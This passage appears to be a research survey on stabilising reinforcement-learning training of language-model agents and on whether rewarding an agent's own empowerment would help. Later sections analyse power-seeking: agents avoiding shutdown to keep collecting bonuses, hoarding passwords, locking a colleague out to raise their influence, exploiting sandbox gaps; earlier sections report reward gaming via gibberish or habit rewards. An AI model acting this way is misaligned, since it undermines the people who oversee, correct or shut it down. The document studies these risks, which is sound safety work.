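$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big[\log p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_j p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\Big].$$

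Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$th passage for task $i$, and $|Z_{i,k}|$ is its length in tokens. If the reasoning fits every task equally well, the estimate is zero. A simpler version counts how often a passage is more likely under its own task than under any other. With eight tasks, a model whose reasoning ignores the task would score about 12.5%, the same as guessing.

The term in square brackets can't exceed $\log P$, the same ceiling as in InfoNCE. Dividing by length creates another problem, because a passage can score higher by carrying the same information in fewer tokens. Reasoning often gets shorter during training, so a rising score wouldn't always mean that the agent's reasoning depended more on its task.

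Wang and colleagues, who mainly trained a 3-billion-parameter model, found that the mutual information estimate fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of data filtering, a rescaled version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. This makes mutual information the better monitor, but the correlation is moderate and probably arises partly because filtering raised both the estimate and success.

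Estimated mutual information is a limited measure, because performance can improve while the estimate gets much worse. In one of the researchers' own experiments, they kept every task but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Weak signals and filtering

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. The gradient from the task reward can be large only if attempts at the same task earn different rewards:

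$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\;\le\;C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)} ,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the attempts' own gradients. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they keep changing the model even when every attempt fails. If that happens often, the researchers argue, these general pressures wear away the differences between the model's reasoning on different tasks.

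Researchers sorted tasks into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The gradient from the task reward grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks. Agents trained on the two quarters with the most varied rewards solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two.

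This is good evidence that varied rewards help. The account of how reasoning becomes generic is less convincing, especially for the KL penalty. The reference model's reasoning presumably depends on the task, so pulling the agent towards it shouldn't by itself make the agent ignore the task. The bound also applies to advantages before GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. That division scales up small differences in reward, which may amplify noise instead of weakening the gradient.

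The remedy is to train mostly on tasks with mixed results. At each step, the researchers rank tasks by the variance of their rewards and keep the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. In Sokoban, this kept about three of eight tasks. Each step was 26% to 41% faster because the model had fewer attempts to learn from.

Filtering improved the best success rate in 30 of 40 comparisons across algorithms, models and tasks, and lowered it in eight. With PPO and the 3-billion-parameter model, success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. In another comparison with what appears to be the same Sokoban set-up, success rose from 15.6% to 23.6%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These are peak scores, so they don't show whether a run later collapsed.

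The first *RAGEN* paper provides more direct evidence on stability. It ranked tasks in a similar way and kept a fixed share of them. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping three quarters delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the whole run.

Filtering works less well when chance causes the variation in rewards. In a version of FrozenLake, its advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the movement was random. Filtering also made GRPO worse in FrozenLake, where most tasks had similar variance, which left little basis for selecting among them. *RAGEN-2* warns that a capable model could learn to make its rewards vary on purpose.

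### Steadying entropy

Xu and colleagues replace the constant push of an entropy bonus with a range. They keep the average entropy $\bar H$ of all earlier training steps and penalise tokens whose entropy $H$ is too far from it:

$$\mathcal{P}=\max(0,\;\kappa_l\bar H-H)+\max(0,\;H-\kappa_r\bar H).$$

For example, with limits $\kappa_l = 0.8$ and $\kappa_r = 1.2$ and a past average of 1 nat, a token with an entropy of 0.5 would receive a penalty of 0.3, and one with 1.1 would receive none. The method, called EPO, adds this penalty to an ordinary entropy bonus and applies the penalty most strongly early in training.

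The table shows average success after training had settled, over three runs, on the kinds of tasks the agents had trained on.

| Environment and model size | Algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion parameters | PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

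The paper's headline gain of 152% comes from the first row, where switching from PPO to GRPO would have achieved most of it without EPO. EPO still seems useful, since average success rose in every row. With PPO in ScienceWorld, it also did much better than the constant bonus alone. An earlier method that adds a clipped entropy term to the advantage did no better than that bonus.

Verma adopted *Clip-Cov* from earlier research. Tokens that already have a high probability and that the current update would strongly reinforce drive entropy down, so Clip-Cov excludes the most extreme 0.02% of them from the update. The search agent's entropy then fluctuated less and less, and by step 750 it was declining slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64. An earlier attempt that only let the probabilities of rare tokens grow faster had delayed the entropy collapse but not prevented it.

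*Harnessing Uncertainty* instead scales each step's advantage, giving less weight to uncertain steps and more to confident ones. It also adds a bonus for reaching a state where the agent is confident about its next step. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised success on ALFWorld from 74.8% to 78.5%. The paper links the bonus to empowerment, but the two can conflict. An agent that is certain of its next action has no effective empowerment over that step.

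Li and colleagues address entropy eruptions with SEAL, which trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a token belongs to a successful attempt. This pushes the model to represent successes and failures differently, so lowering the probability of one interferes less with the other. The success rate rose in all 16 comparisons on ALFWorld and WebShop. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 81.0% to 83.8% on ALFWorld. The 1-billion-parameter model that had collapsed to zero on WebShop reached 79.7%.

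### Holding the model near its starting point

Experiments with the KL penalty have given conflicting results. In *RAGEN*, removing it raised success and kept training stable for longer. But when Zhou and colleagues removed it from their mathematics runs, training failed to converge. The tasks and other settings differed, so the penalty may help in some set-ups and hurt in others. In *RAGEN-2*, strengthening the penalty kept the policy close to the reference policy but did not make the policy's reasoning depend more on the task.

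Zhou and colleagues propose applying a KL penalty to the model's prompts instead of its responses. The penalty compares the probabilities the model assigns to the prompt text with those it assigned before reinforcement learning. It doesn't act directly on the responses, which leaves the model freer to explore, although the probabilities of prompts and responses depend on the same weights. The full method, ERPO, also gives more weight to prompts that were typical under the original model.

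Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.4% with GRPO to 33.6%. This average covers many levels of sampling randomness, and the gain can depend heavily on the level. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% at ordinary levels and from 57.2% to 82.8% at high levels.

When training was extended to 1,000 steps, GRPO began to deteriorate after about 400, first at high randomness and later at every level. ERPO declined less, but its entropy could still rise suddenly. All of these experiments used single-turn mathematics problems, so there is no evidence yet that ERPO stabilises an agent that acts over many turns.

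### What a new bonus has to beat

Anyone proposing a new bonus to stabilise training should compare it with these remedies in the same set-up, because published baselines differ too much for comparisons across papers. *Harnessing Uncertainty* and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* both trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld with GRPO, but their baselines averaged 71% and 81% respectively across the six task types. That gap is larger than the improvement from either paper's remedy.

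Training can be stable without improving the agent. The sixth and last version of Verma's coding agent trained stably for 146 steps but didn't learn to fix more bugs, probably because the tasks were too hard for the model to learn from.

An extra reward can also create a new failure. In Verma's search agent, a reward that combined correct answers with good search habits kept rising for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the agent had learned to earn reward for its search habits. Verma solved this by making the reward for habits depend on a correct answer. None of four attempts to normalise each part of the reward separately beat that version, apparently because the smaller parts obscured the signal for correctness.

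## Would rewarding empowerment steady the training of language model agents?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewards a language model agent for its own empowerment and measures whether training becomes steadier. A few researchers have suggested using empowerment in training, but not to reduce instability. The case for this use therefore rests on reasoning about what empowerment rewards and why training fails.

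### Where the proposal comes from

Song and colleagues' estimator began as a project at MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety. MATS's project page, *EELMA*, lists "Integration with RL as an alignment objective" among the estimator's expected uses but doesn't explain how it would work. The rest of the page treats power-seeking agents as a threat, so the objective might even be to keep an agent's empowerment low.

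In an appendix, Song and colleagues call EELMA's use as a training objective "a promising direction for future work". They note that earlier researchers trained agents on empowerment in grid worlds without giving them a goal. They also warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language model to increase the empowerment of the person using it rather than its own. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the important decisions to the person.

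Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, doubt that empowerment can work directly for language models, because training these models involves no environment dynamics. The objection is fair for a model that writes a single answer. But an agent with tools has an environment, and a contrastive estimator can learn from recorded results without knowing the rules that produced them.

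The idea that empowerment steadies training comes from Schneider, Krug and colleagues' untested explanation of their grid-world results. For language model agents, the argument would need five premises:

1. Much instability comes from exploration that collapses, or that varies words without varying consequences.
2. Empowerment rewards only variety that reliably changes the future.
3. A bonus for empowerment would therefore sustain useful exploration without rewarding incoherence.
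4. Researchers can estimate empowerment while the policy changes, without adding more noise than the bonus removes.
5. The bonus leaves the task reward in charge.

### Stuck agents and unstable training

Language model agents can get stuck during training. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld's household tasks with GiGPO. In 45% of its steps, the agent repeated an earlier action or got an observation it had already seen. In one example, an agent issues the same invalid command until it runs out of steps. In another, an agent goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

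Zhang and Zhang describe a related problem, exploration contraction, in which agents that reason before each action choose from a narrower range of actions and settle on a policy too early. Helm and Gurevych report that models learning to use a tool for zooming in on images tend to abandon it if only correct answers earn a reward. At first the models answer worse with the tool than without it, so they stop using it before they have learned how.

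More randomness doesn't reliably steady training. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), an ordinary entropy bonus raised a model's entropy during training, but the entropy spiked after step 1,500.

However, a stuck agent can still be stable. An agent that opens the same drawer forty times is wasting its attempts, but its policy may hardly change from one update to the next. The first premise fits entropy collapse well but other failures less well. If entropy rises sharply because an agent's attempts are too similar, as Li, Im and Li argue, then more varied attempts might help. But Xu and colleagues attribute swings in entropy partly to the fact that the same weights control every turn, which a new bonus wouldn't change. There is also no obvious reason why a bonus for influence would prevent a few large updates from changing the policy too much.

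### What counts as a different future

The second premise is true by definition, but the designer decides what counts as "the future". *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on assigning credit within teams of language model agents, distinguishes a choice's influence on the response, on the answer the response contains, and on the reward for that answer. The answer depends only on the response and the reward only on the answer, so information about the choice can be lost at each stage but never gained.

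Suppose a code selects one of four equally likely ways for the file agent to finish its task. Two give the correct location in different words, and two give different wrong locations.

| What the designer measures | Two codes succeed | All four succeed, in different words |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Answer | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Reward | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A response-level bonus rewards the agent for varying its wording. At the other two levels, an agent that learns to succeed every time loses its whole bonus. The designer would do better to measure something in between, such as which folders the agent has opened, because an agent can take different routes and still find the file.

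A different outcome isn't necessarily a useful one. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points out that small, easily detected differences in behaviour may be enough to satisfy a mutual-information objective. Its method has agents compete in games, so they learn movements that help them win, and uses mutual information to sort those movements into a small set of skills. A language model agent would similarly need the task reward to make its varied behaviour useful.

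Varied error messages are the most obvious problem, as Song and colleagues found when small models scored highly by inventing invalid tool calls. Designers can reduce it by recording every error as the same outcome. If an agent chooses evenly among two valid calls and six invalid ones, each with its own error message, its effective empowerment is 3 bits. Merging the errors lowers this to 1.06 bits. The agent can then raise it to 1.58 bits by making invalid calls a third of the time instead of three quarters, so the bonus discourages most errors but not all.

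The second premise is therefore reasonable if the designer knows the task well enough to choose a good outcome variable.

### Control without reading the request

Empowerment measures influence from a given state, so a policy can score well even if its actions don't depend on its instructions. Suppose there are four equally likely requests, each naming a different folder, and the agent can open one folder. Let $X$ be the request, which is part of the agent's state, and $A$ the folder the agent opens.

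| Policy | Input dependence, $I(X;A)$ | Effective empowerment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the same folder | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Opens any folder at random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Opens the right folder or the next one, with equal probability | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Always opens the right folder | 2 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The policy with the most empowerment is no better than one that always opens the same folder, and the perfect policy has none. The two measures compete because

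$$H(A)=I(X;A)+H(A\mid X).$$

Since each action here has its own result, effective empowerment equals $H(A\mid X)$, which measures how much the agent's actions still vary once the request is known. With four folders, effective empowerment and input dependence can add up to at most 2 bits. The sum reaches that limit when the agent uses all four folders equally often, and each extra bit of empowerment then reduces input dependence by one bit.

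Wang and colleagues use the same identity in *RAGEN-2*, with the agent's reasoning in place of its actions. They measure how much the reasoning depends on the input, whereas empowerment measures the agent's control over later states. An agent with template collapse can act very differently on different attempts, in ways unrelated to the request, and still receive a large empowerment bonus.

There are two good replies. First, a small bonus does little harm once the agent has begun to succeed. If the right folder earns a reward of 1 and each nat of empowerment earns $\alpha$, the best policy opens the right folder with probability

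$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha}+3}.$$

That is 71% with $\alpha=0.5$ but 99.99% with $\alpha=0.1$. Second, an agent often has to read its surroundings to influence them. In WebArena, for example, agents select parts of a page by number, so an agent that ignored the page would mostly choose numbers that do nothing. A bonus would reward it for reading the page, though still not for reading the request.

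An empowerment bonus might therefore help an agent learn to operate its environment. But it would not directly protect against template collapse, so designers would need to monitor input dependence separately.

### UpSkill

The nearest training evidence is *UpSkill*, in which Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for mutual information between a skill code and the text of the response. They aimed to improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct.

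Each prompt starts with a label such as "Strategy 3", drawn at random from five. If the model answers problem $x$ under code $z$ with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, its bonus is

$$r_{\text{MI}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac1N\sum_{z'=1}^{N}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $N$ is the number of codes. A token earns a positive score if the chosen code makes it more likely than the codes do on average. The full reward is

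$$r=r_{\text{correct}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{MI}}-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{KL}}$ is the usual penalty for leaving the original model. GRPO then updates the model.

Distinct strategies can help if they succeed on different problems. If a model has a 50% chance on every attempt, two attempts give it a 75% chance of at least one success. If one strategy has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but trying each once gives a 91% chance of at least one success. Shah and colleagues prove that the improvement in pass@k rises with mutual information under two assumptions. The strategies must together reproduce the original model's distribution of responses, and a strategy that departs further from that distribution must also differ more in its success rate. The second assumption is doubtful for language, because answering in Spanish changes nearly every word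 but may not change the chance of being right.

Shah and colleagues treat the bonus as an estimate of mutual information, but the formula can give much larger values. The true value is at most $\ln 5=1.61$ nats, because a response can at most identify which of five codes produced it. The formula, however, can count the same information again at every token. If one code always produces the letter "a" and another always produces "b", whatever text comes before, the first letter identifies the code. A ten-letter response then carries 1 bit, but the formula gives 10. In the training logs, the average score at the end of a run ranged from −4.26 to 8.05, and both extremes are impossible for mutual information among five codes.

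The bonus thus favours responses that show their code throughout. This may be one reason a Qwen model learned to answer in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax depending on the code.

#### A small arithmetic task

The first experiment used a tiny transformer, which received three digits and had to write a calculation with two of them that gave the third. The table shows its accuracy after different kinds of training, all of which used groups of five attempts.

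| Training | One attempt | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 66.5% |
| Correctness reward only | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Correctness reward and mutual-information bonus | 39.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctness reward and KL penalty | 90.8% | 94.0% |

With the correctness reward alone, token entropy fell from 0.723 to 0.013, and five attempts were no better than one. With the bonus, entropy ended at 0.768, which is direct evidence that rewarding mutual information can prevent entropy collapse. But single attempts became half as accurate, and an ordinary KL penalty did better on both measures. Adding the bonus to that penalty lowered both scores, even at the smallest weight tested.

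#### Word problems

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Shah and colleagues trained small add-ons to three language models on 2,000 problems and tested them on another 500. In the table, the first figure is accuracy on one attempt and the second is the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Where there were several runs, the table shows the run with the best second figure.

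| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% / 86.0% | 58.5% / 89.8% | 64.7% / 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.0% / 90.4% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 78.0% / 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 31.2% / 70.4% | 36.2% / 75.6% | 20.4% / 60.6% |

Qwen improved on both measures. With five attempts per problem, Llama solved four more of the 500 problems than it did with ordinary training, but its single-attempt accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower. Its logged mutual-information score averaged −0.57 at the end of that run, so the gain is hard to attribute to the bonus. The smallest model got worse on both measures.

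Qwen and Llama also improved without any correctness reward, which shows that the bonus can help by itself. But these runs often collapsed, so the researchers used the last version saved before the collapse.

The results on stability are discouraging. Shah and colleagues reported only runs in which correctness improved and, where there was a bonus, the mutual-information score also rose. At the two learning rates used both with and without the bonus, four of six runs without it met these criteria, compared with five of twelve runs with it. Some of the other seven bonus runs may have been excluded only because the score didn't rise. But four of the twelve bonus runs ended with training accuracy below 17%, including two at 0%.

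A common cause was "gibberish" modes. If each code produces its own kind of nonsense, the code is easy to identify and the bonus is high. The smallest model often repeated a word or phrase indefinitely. A KL penalty helped here too, raising that model's five-attempt score from 62.0% to 71.2% when it trained on mutual information without a correctness reward.

#### Text as the outcome

UpSkill shows that a mutual-information bonus can sustain variety but can also reward incoherence. Whether an empowerment bonus would do the same depends on the outcome it measures.

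In UpSkill, the outcome is the model's own response. GSM8K has no folders or web pages to change, so the model can vary only its words. If the state is the text so far, this is a kind of effective empowerment over the transcript. For an agent with a command line, a designer could instead measure the effect of the agent's code on the computer. Different kinds of nonsense code would then mostly produce errors, and would earn little reward if the designer counted all errors as one outcome.

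So UpSkill's gibberish doesn't refute the third premise for an agent whose bonus depends on tool results. But its successes don't support it either, because producing five kinds of text is much easier than putting a computer into five different states.

### A reward that moves with the policy

UpSkill's bonus is easier to compute than an empowerment bonus would be, because the model can calculate the probability of its own tokens. There is no known formula for the probability that a web page will appear several steps after a click, so an empowerment bonus would need a learned estimate.

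Shah and colleagues tried to reward differences in meaning instead of wording. They turned each response into an embedding and estimated mutual information from the distances between embeddings, using 30 responses per problem. The estimates were noisy and often destabilised training. With Qwen, some strategies became incoherent or repetitive.

Other estimators have had similar problems. EELMA's training collapsed when Song and colleagues adjusted too much of its text encoder, and a more flexible classifier made Ji and colleagues' robot agents much less stable. Garg and colleagues adapted several estimators, including EELMA, to recordings made by another policy and report that none worked well. This matters for an agent in training because its recordings from even a few updates ago come from a slightly different policy.

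The correct bonus changes as the agent learns, even in a fixed environment. If the agent chooses an action with probability $p$, and no other action produces the same result, the action's score is $\log_2(1/p)$, which falls as $p$ rises.

| Action | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct password, early in training | 50% | 1 bit |
| Correct password, late in training | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| Wrong password, late in training | 1% | 6.6 bits |

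With a perfect estimator, this could help prevent collapse, because the bonus for an action shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to take it. An estimator that lags behind the policy would still give a bonus of 1 bit for the correct password after the agent had learned to type it. The bonus would then reinforce that habit for a while before discouraging it, which could make the policy oscillate.

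The decoder-based bonus of Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya can reduce the lag. When every action has a distinct result, the right decoder doesn't depend on the policy, so only the policy's probability for the action changes. But for a language model that reasons first, that probability is hard to calculate exactly, because the same command can follow many different passages of reasoning and its overall probability is an average over all of them.

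The overhead of an estimator is less of an obstacle. Song and colleagues put it at about 5% on top of collecting the recordings in WebArena, and their estimates settled with about half the data. But they used 800 attempts for Tower of Hanoi and 1,600 for some of the grid-world tests. If half were enough there too, each estimate would still need at least 400 attempts from an agent that wasn't changing.

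The fourth premise is the weakest of the five. Ji and colleagues have shown that a carefully designed estimator can train alongside a changing robot policy, but for language model agents, the only evidence is that similar estimates are fragile.

### Keeping the task reward in charge

A small weight on the bonus doesn't guarantee that the task reward will dominate. With GRPO, the weight cancels out whenever all attempts at a task earn the same task reward. Suppose four attempts all log in successfully, but one first types a wrong password. If the mistake earns that attempt a larger bonus and the other three earn equal bonuses, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, however small the weight.

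*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) warns that an exploration bonus can become a "competing and distorting objective" in the training of language models. Its method, IMAGINE, calculates advantages from the task reward before adding the bonus, so a small bonus stays small. It also gives the bonus only to incorrect attempts, so no attempt in the login example would receive one.

Helm and Gurevych do the reverse and pay their bonus only when the answer is correct. In their task, a model looks at a large image, chooses a region to enlarge and then continues reasoning. For each correct answer, the researchers create a decoy by enlarging a slightly different region. They then compare how likely the model's later text $M$ is after the real call $c$ and the decoy $c'$:

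$$\tilde r=\ln\frac{2\,p(M\mid c)}{p(M\mid c)+p(M\mid c')}.$$

The score is zero if the choice of region does not affect the later text, and it approaches $\ln 2$ if the text makes sense only after the real call. The training version adds up a similar score for each token and limits the result.

The researchers could have drawn the decoys from the model's own choices, which would have made the bonus a bound on mutual information. They decided against it because that would encourage varied tool calls. Most of their questions have only one region worth enlarging, so the agent should use its tool reliably without using it in many ways.

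Models trained with this bonus averaged 75.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for models trained with a simpler bonus for any tool use in a correct attempt. After further training without the tool bonuses, the averages were 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively. The contrast with a decoy seems to help, but only by about a point.

Giving the bonus only for correct attempts stops the agent from earning it through failure, but provides no guidance when every attempt fails, which is when exploration matters most. Giving it only for incorrect attempts provides that guidance, but an agent could learn to fail in distinctive ways. Adding the bonus after the advantages are calculated and reducing its weight as success improves would probably be the safest combination. With such precautions, the fifth premise is plausible, but it doesn't hold for a bonus simply added to the reward.

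### A cheaper alternative

Dupty and colleagues' method avoids most of these difficulties. The agent keeps a list of the observations it has seen during an attempt and loses a small amount of reward whenever one repeats. This only requires comparing text, so no estimator is needed. Each penalty is a fortieth of the reward for success, so the penalties for twenty repeats add up to half of that reward.

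The researchers trained two agents with PPO for 100 steps on ALFWorld, with identical settings except for the penalty. The table gives the agents' results in rooms they hadn't seen during training.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Information-gathering actions that reveal something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Different locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
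| Attempts in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per attempt | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The agent with the penalty also succeeded considerably more often. It began to explore more widely before its success rate improved, which is consistent with exploration causing the improvement. After 300 steps, agents trained with the penalty solved 94.0% of the tasks, compared with a published 86.7% for GiGPO.

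On WebShop, success was 78.3%, against a published 65.0% for GiGPO, but the share of repetitive steps was nearly the same, at 41% and 43%. Less repetition therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference in success. The researchers also didn't test whether the penalty prevents a later collapse, so the results are evidence for better exploration but not yet for steadier training.

Still, an empowerment bonus would have to work better than this penalty to justify the added complexity. It might where observations change by themselves, as on the noisy screen. An agent could reload a page with rotating advertisements forever without being penalized, but an accurate empowerment bonus wouldn't reward those changes. Tests in ALFWorld can't show that advantage, because its replies come from a fixed set of sentences and the same situation always produces the same text.

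## Power-seeking and the choice of whom to empower

Another advantage of a repetition penalty over an empowerment bonus is that it gives the agent no incentive to seek more access. An agent rewarded for control over its future gets more reward by gaining passwords, resources and time in operation. The web agents' valid logins scored highly for this reason, and Ji and colleagues' agents gathered materials in Crafter without being given a task. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* warns in its ethics statement that training an assistant to empower itself would create "a general power-seeking agent".

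An agent that has been shut down can no longer act, so it has no power. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that a power-seeking AI will therefore avoid shutdown under nearly any definition of power.

### Options as a means to other goals

An agent might seek power even if nobody rewards it for doing so, because having options helps with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose the file agent can either let its owner shut it down or carry on and settle into any of three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that cares about long-run reward carries on in the other 18.

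The theorem compares two choices that lead to separate sets of long-run futures. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, at least as many reassignments of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), gives a stronger result for a small environment much like the example, where at least three quarters of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown.

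Turner and colleagues assume a finite, fully observable world and an optimal policy. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards instead of arbitrary ones. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The sequel doesn't require optimality or full observability, only that changing an agent's objective can redirect its choices.

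Neither result shows which objective a particular model will learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that fit an agent's training rewards and prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But the proof makes the strong assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of those goals, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out. This seems doubtful for a language model, whose earlier training on text presumably makes some goals much more likely than others.

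Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that valuing power is different from pursuing it at any cost. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Showing that AI agents threaten humanity would require showing that they want power enough to accept catastrophic harm to people, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this.

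### Control as the reward itself

Most of these objections have less force against an agent trained on an empowerment bonus, because the designer has supplied the desire for options directly. Such an agent also has less reason to stop acquiring them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V_R^*(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The average is over possible reward functions. Suppose the agent can move to any of $k$ final states and stay there, and each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. POWER is then $k/(k+1)$, while potential empowerment is $\log_2 k$.

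| Final states available | POWER | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 19.93 bits |

An agent that values options only as a means to another goal gains almost nothing when its options increase from a thousand to a million. An agent rewarded for each bit of empowerment gains as much from that increase as from going from one option to a thousand. An agent with another goal can also still get a high reward from being shut down if its goal calls for it, while an agent rewarded only for empowerment gets none.

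The incentive to avoid shutdown is strongest for potential empowerment. A skill-learning agent that maximises effective empowerment could treat shutdown as one more distinguishable destination, like the closet in the earlier example. But if the bonus accumulates at every step, the agent again has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would lose all future bonuses.

Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. By the logic of Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sophisticated agent would value these states about equally, but points out that this reply undermines arguments based on counting states. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment, however, would enter Dreamland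 if its sensors could distinguish enough of the states. A designer could therefore use Dreamland to divert the agent from seeking power over people, but the agent would then do no useful work.

### Limiting the incentive

Even if the bonus is kept small as a precaution, bonuses on every turn can add up to more than the reward for finishing, as in the tree-chopping task. The agent then has an incentive to keep running.

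Fading the bonus to zero removes that incentive by the end of training, but the agent may keep the habits it learned. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that models trained on vast amounts of text are much less likely to make such mistakes. This is plausible for an error as obvious as hoarding keys, but a habit of using every password the agent finds would be harder to notice, because logging in often helps with the task.

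Designers can also restrict which variables count toward empowerment, as Ji and colleagues did with SEE. This removes the direct reward for acquiring anything else, but other people may affect the same variables. Suppose a designer rewards the agent for controlling one on/off setting in a shared folder, and a colleague reverses the agent's choice one time in ten. The agent's influence is then 0.53 bits, and it can raise this to 1 bit by locking the colleague out. The restricted objective also doesn't penalize the agent for damaging variables it leaves out.

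Training in a sandbox, a closed copy of a computer system, limits the harm an agent can do while it learns, but doesn't change what it learns to seek. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent that finds it can reach more states and may receive a larger bonus. After training, the agent takes its habits into a system with real accounts and files, and good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of what it will do there.

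Using empowerment only for monitoring avoids creating an incentive to seek power. Song and colleagues use it this way, and in two text games their estimator gave much higher scores to moves that led somewhere new than to invalid moves. A monitor could flag similar jumps in a web agent's influence, although it might miss an agent that gains access routinely. But this option gives up the original proposal, because a score outside the training objective can steady training only by warning developers to intervene.

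### Rewarding the person's empowerment

Another option is to reward the agent for increasing somebody else's control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) traces this idea to 2017, when Salge and Polani proposed a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics that included keeping human empowerment high. *AvE* (2020) turned it into a method for assistants. The assistant estimates how many different places a person could end up in and acts to increase that variety, for example by moving blocks that trap the person in a corner. It doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

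Myers and colleagues, whose bound relates a person's empowerment to their average reward, built an assistant that learns to increase the influence of the person's actions on later states. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), rewards the assistant with the difference between two InfoNCE scores, only one of which includes the person's action. The SAC algorithm uses this reward to update the assistant while the scoring functions continue to train on new experience. A constant error in the scores does little harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Song and colleagues later adapted the subtraction of InfoNCE scores for EELMA.

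In a grid with two obstacles, ESR ended up about as good as *AvE* but learned more slowly. With five to ten obstacles, ESR did better than *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooking game, using a network trained to imitate human players in place of a person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
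|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
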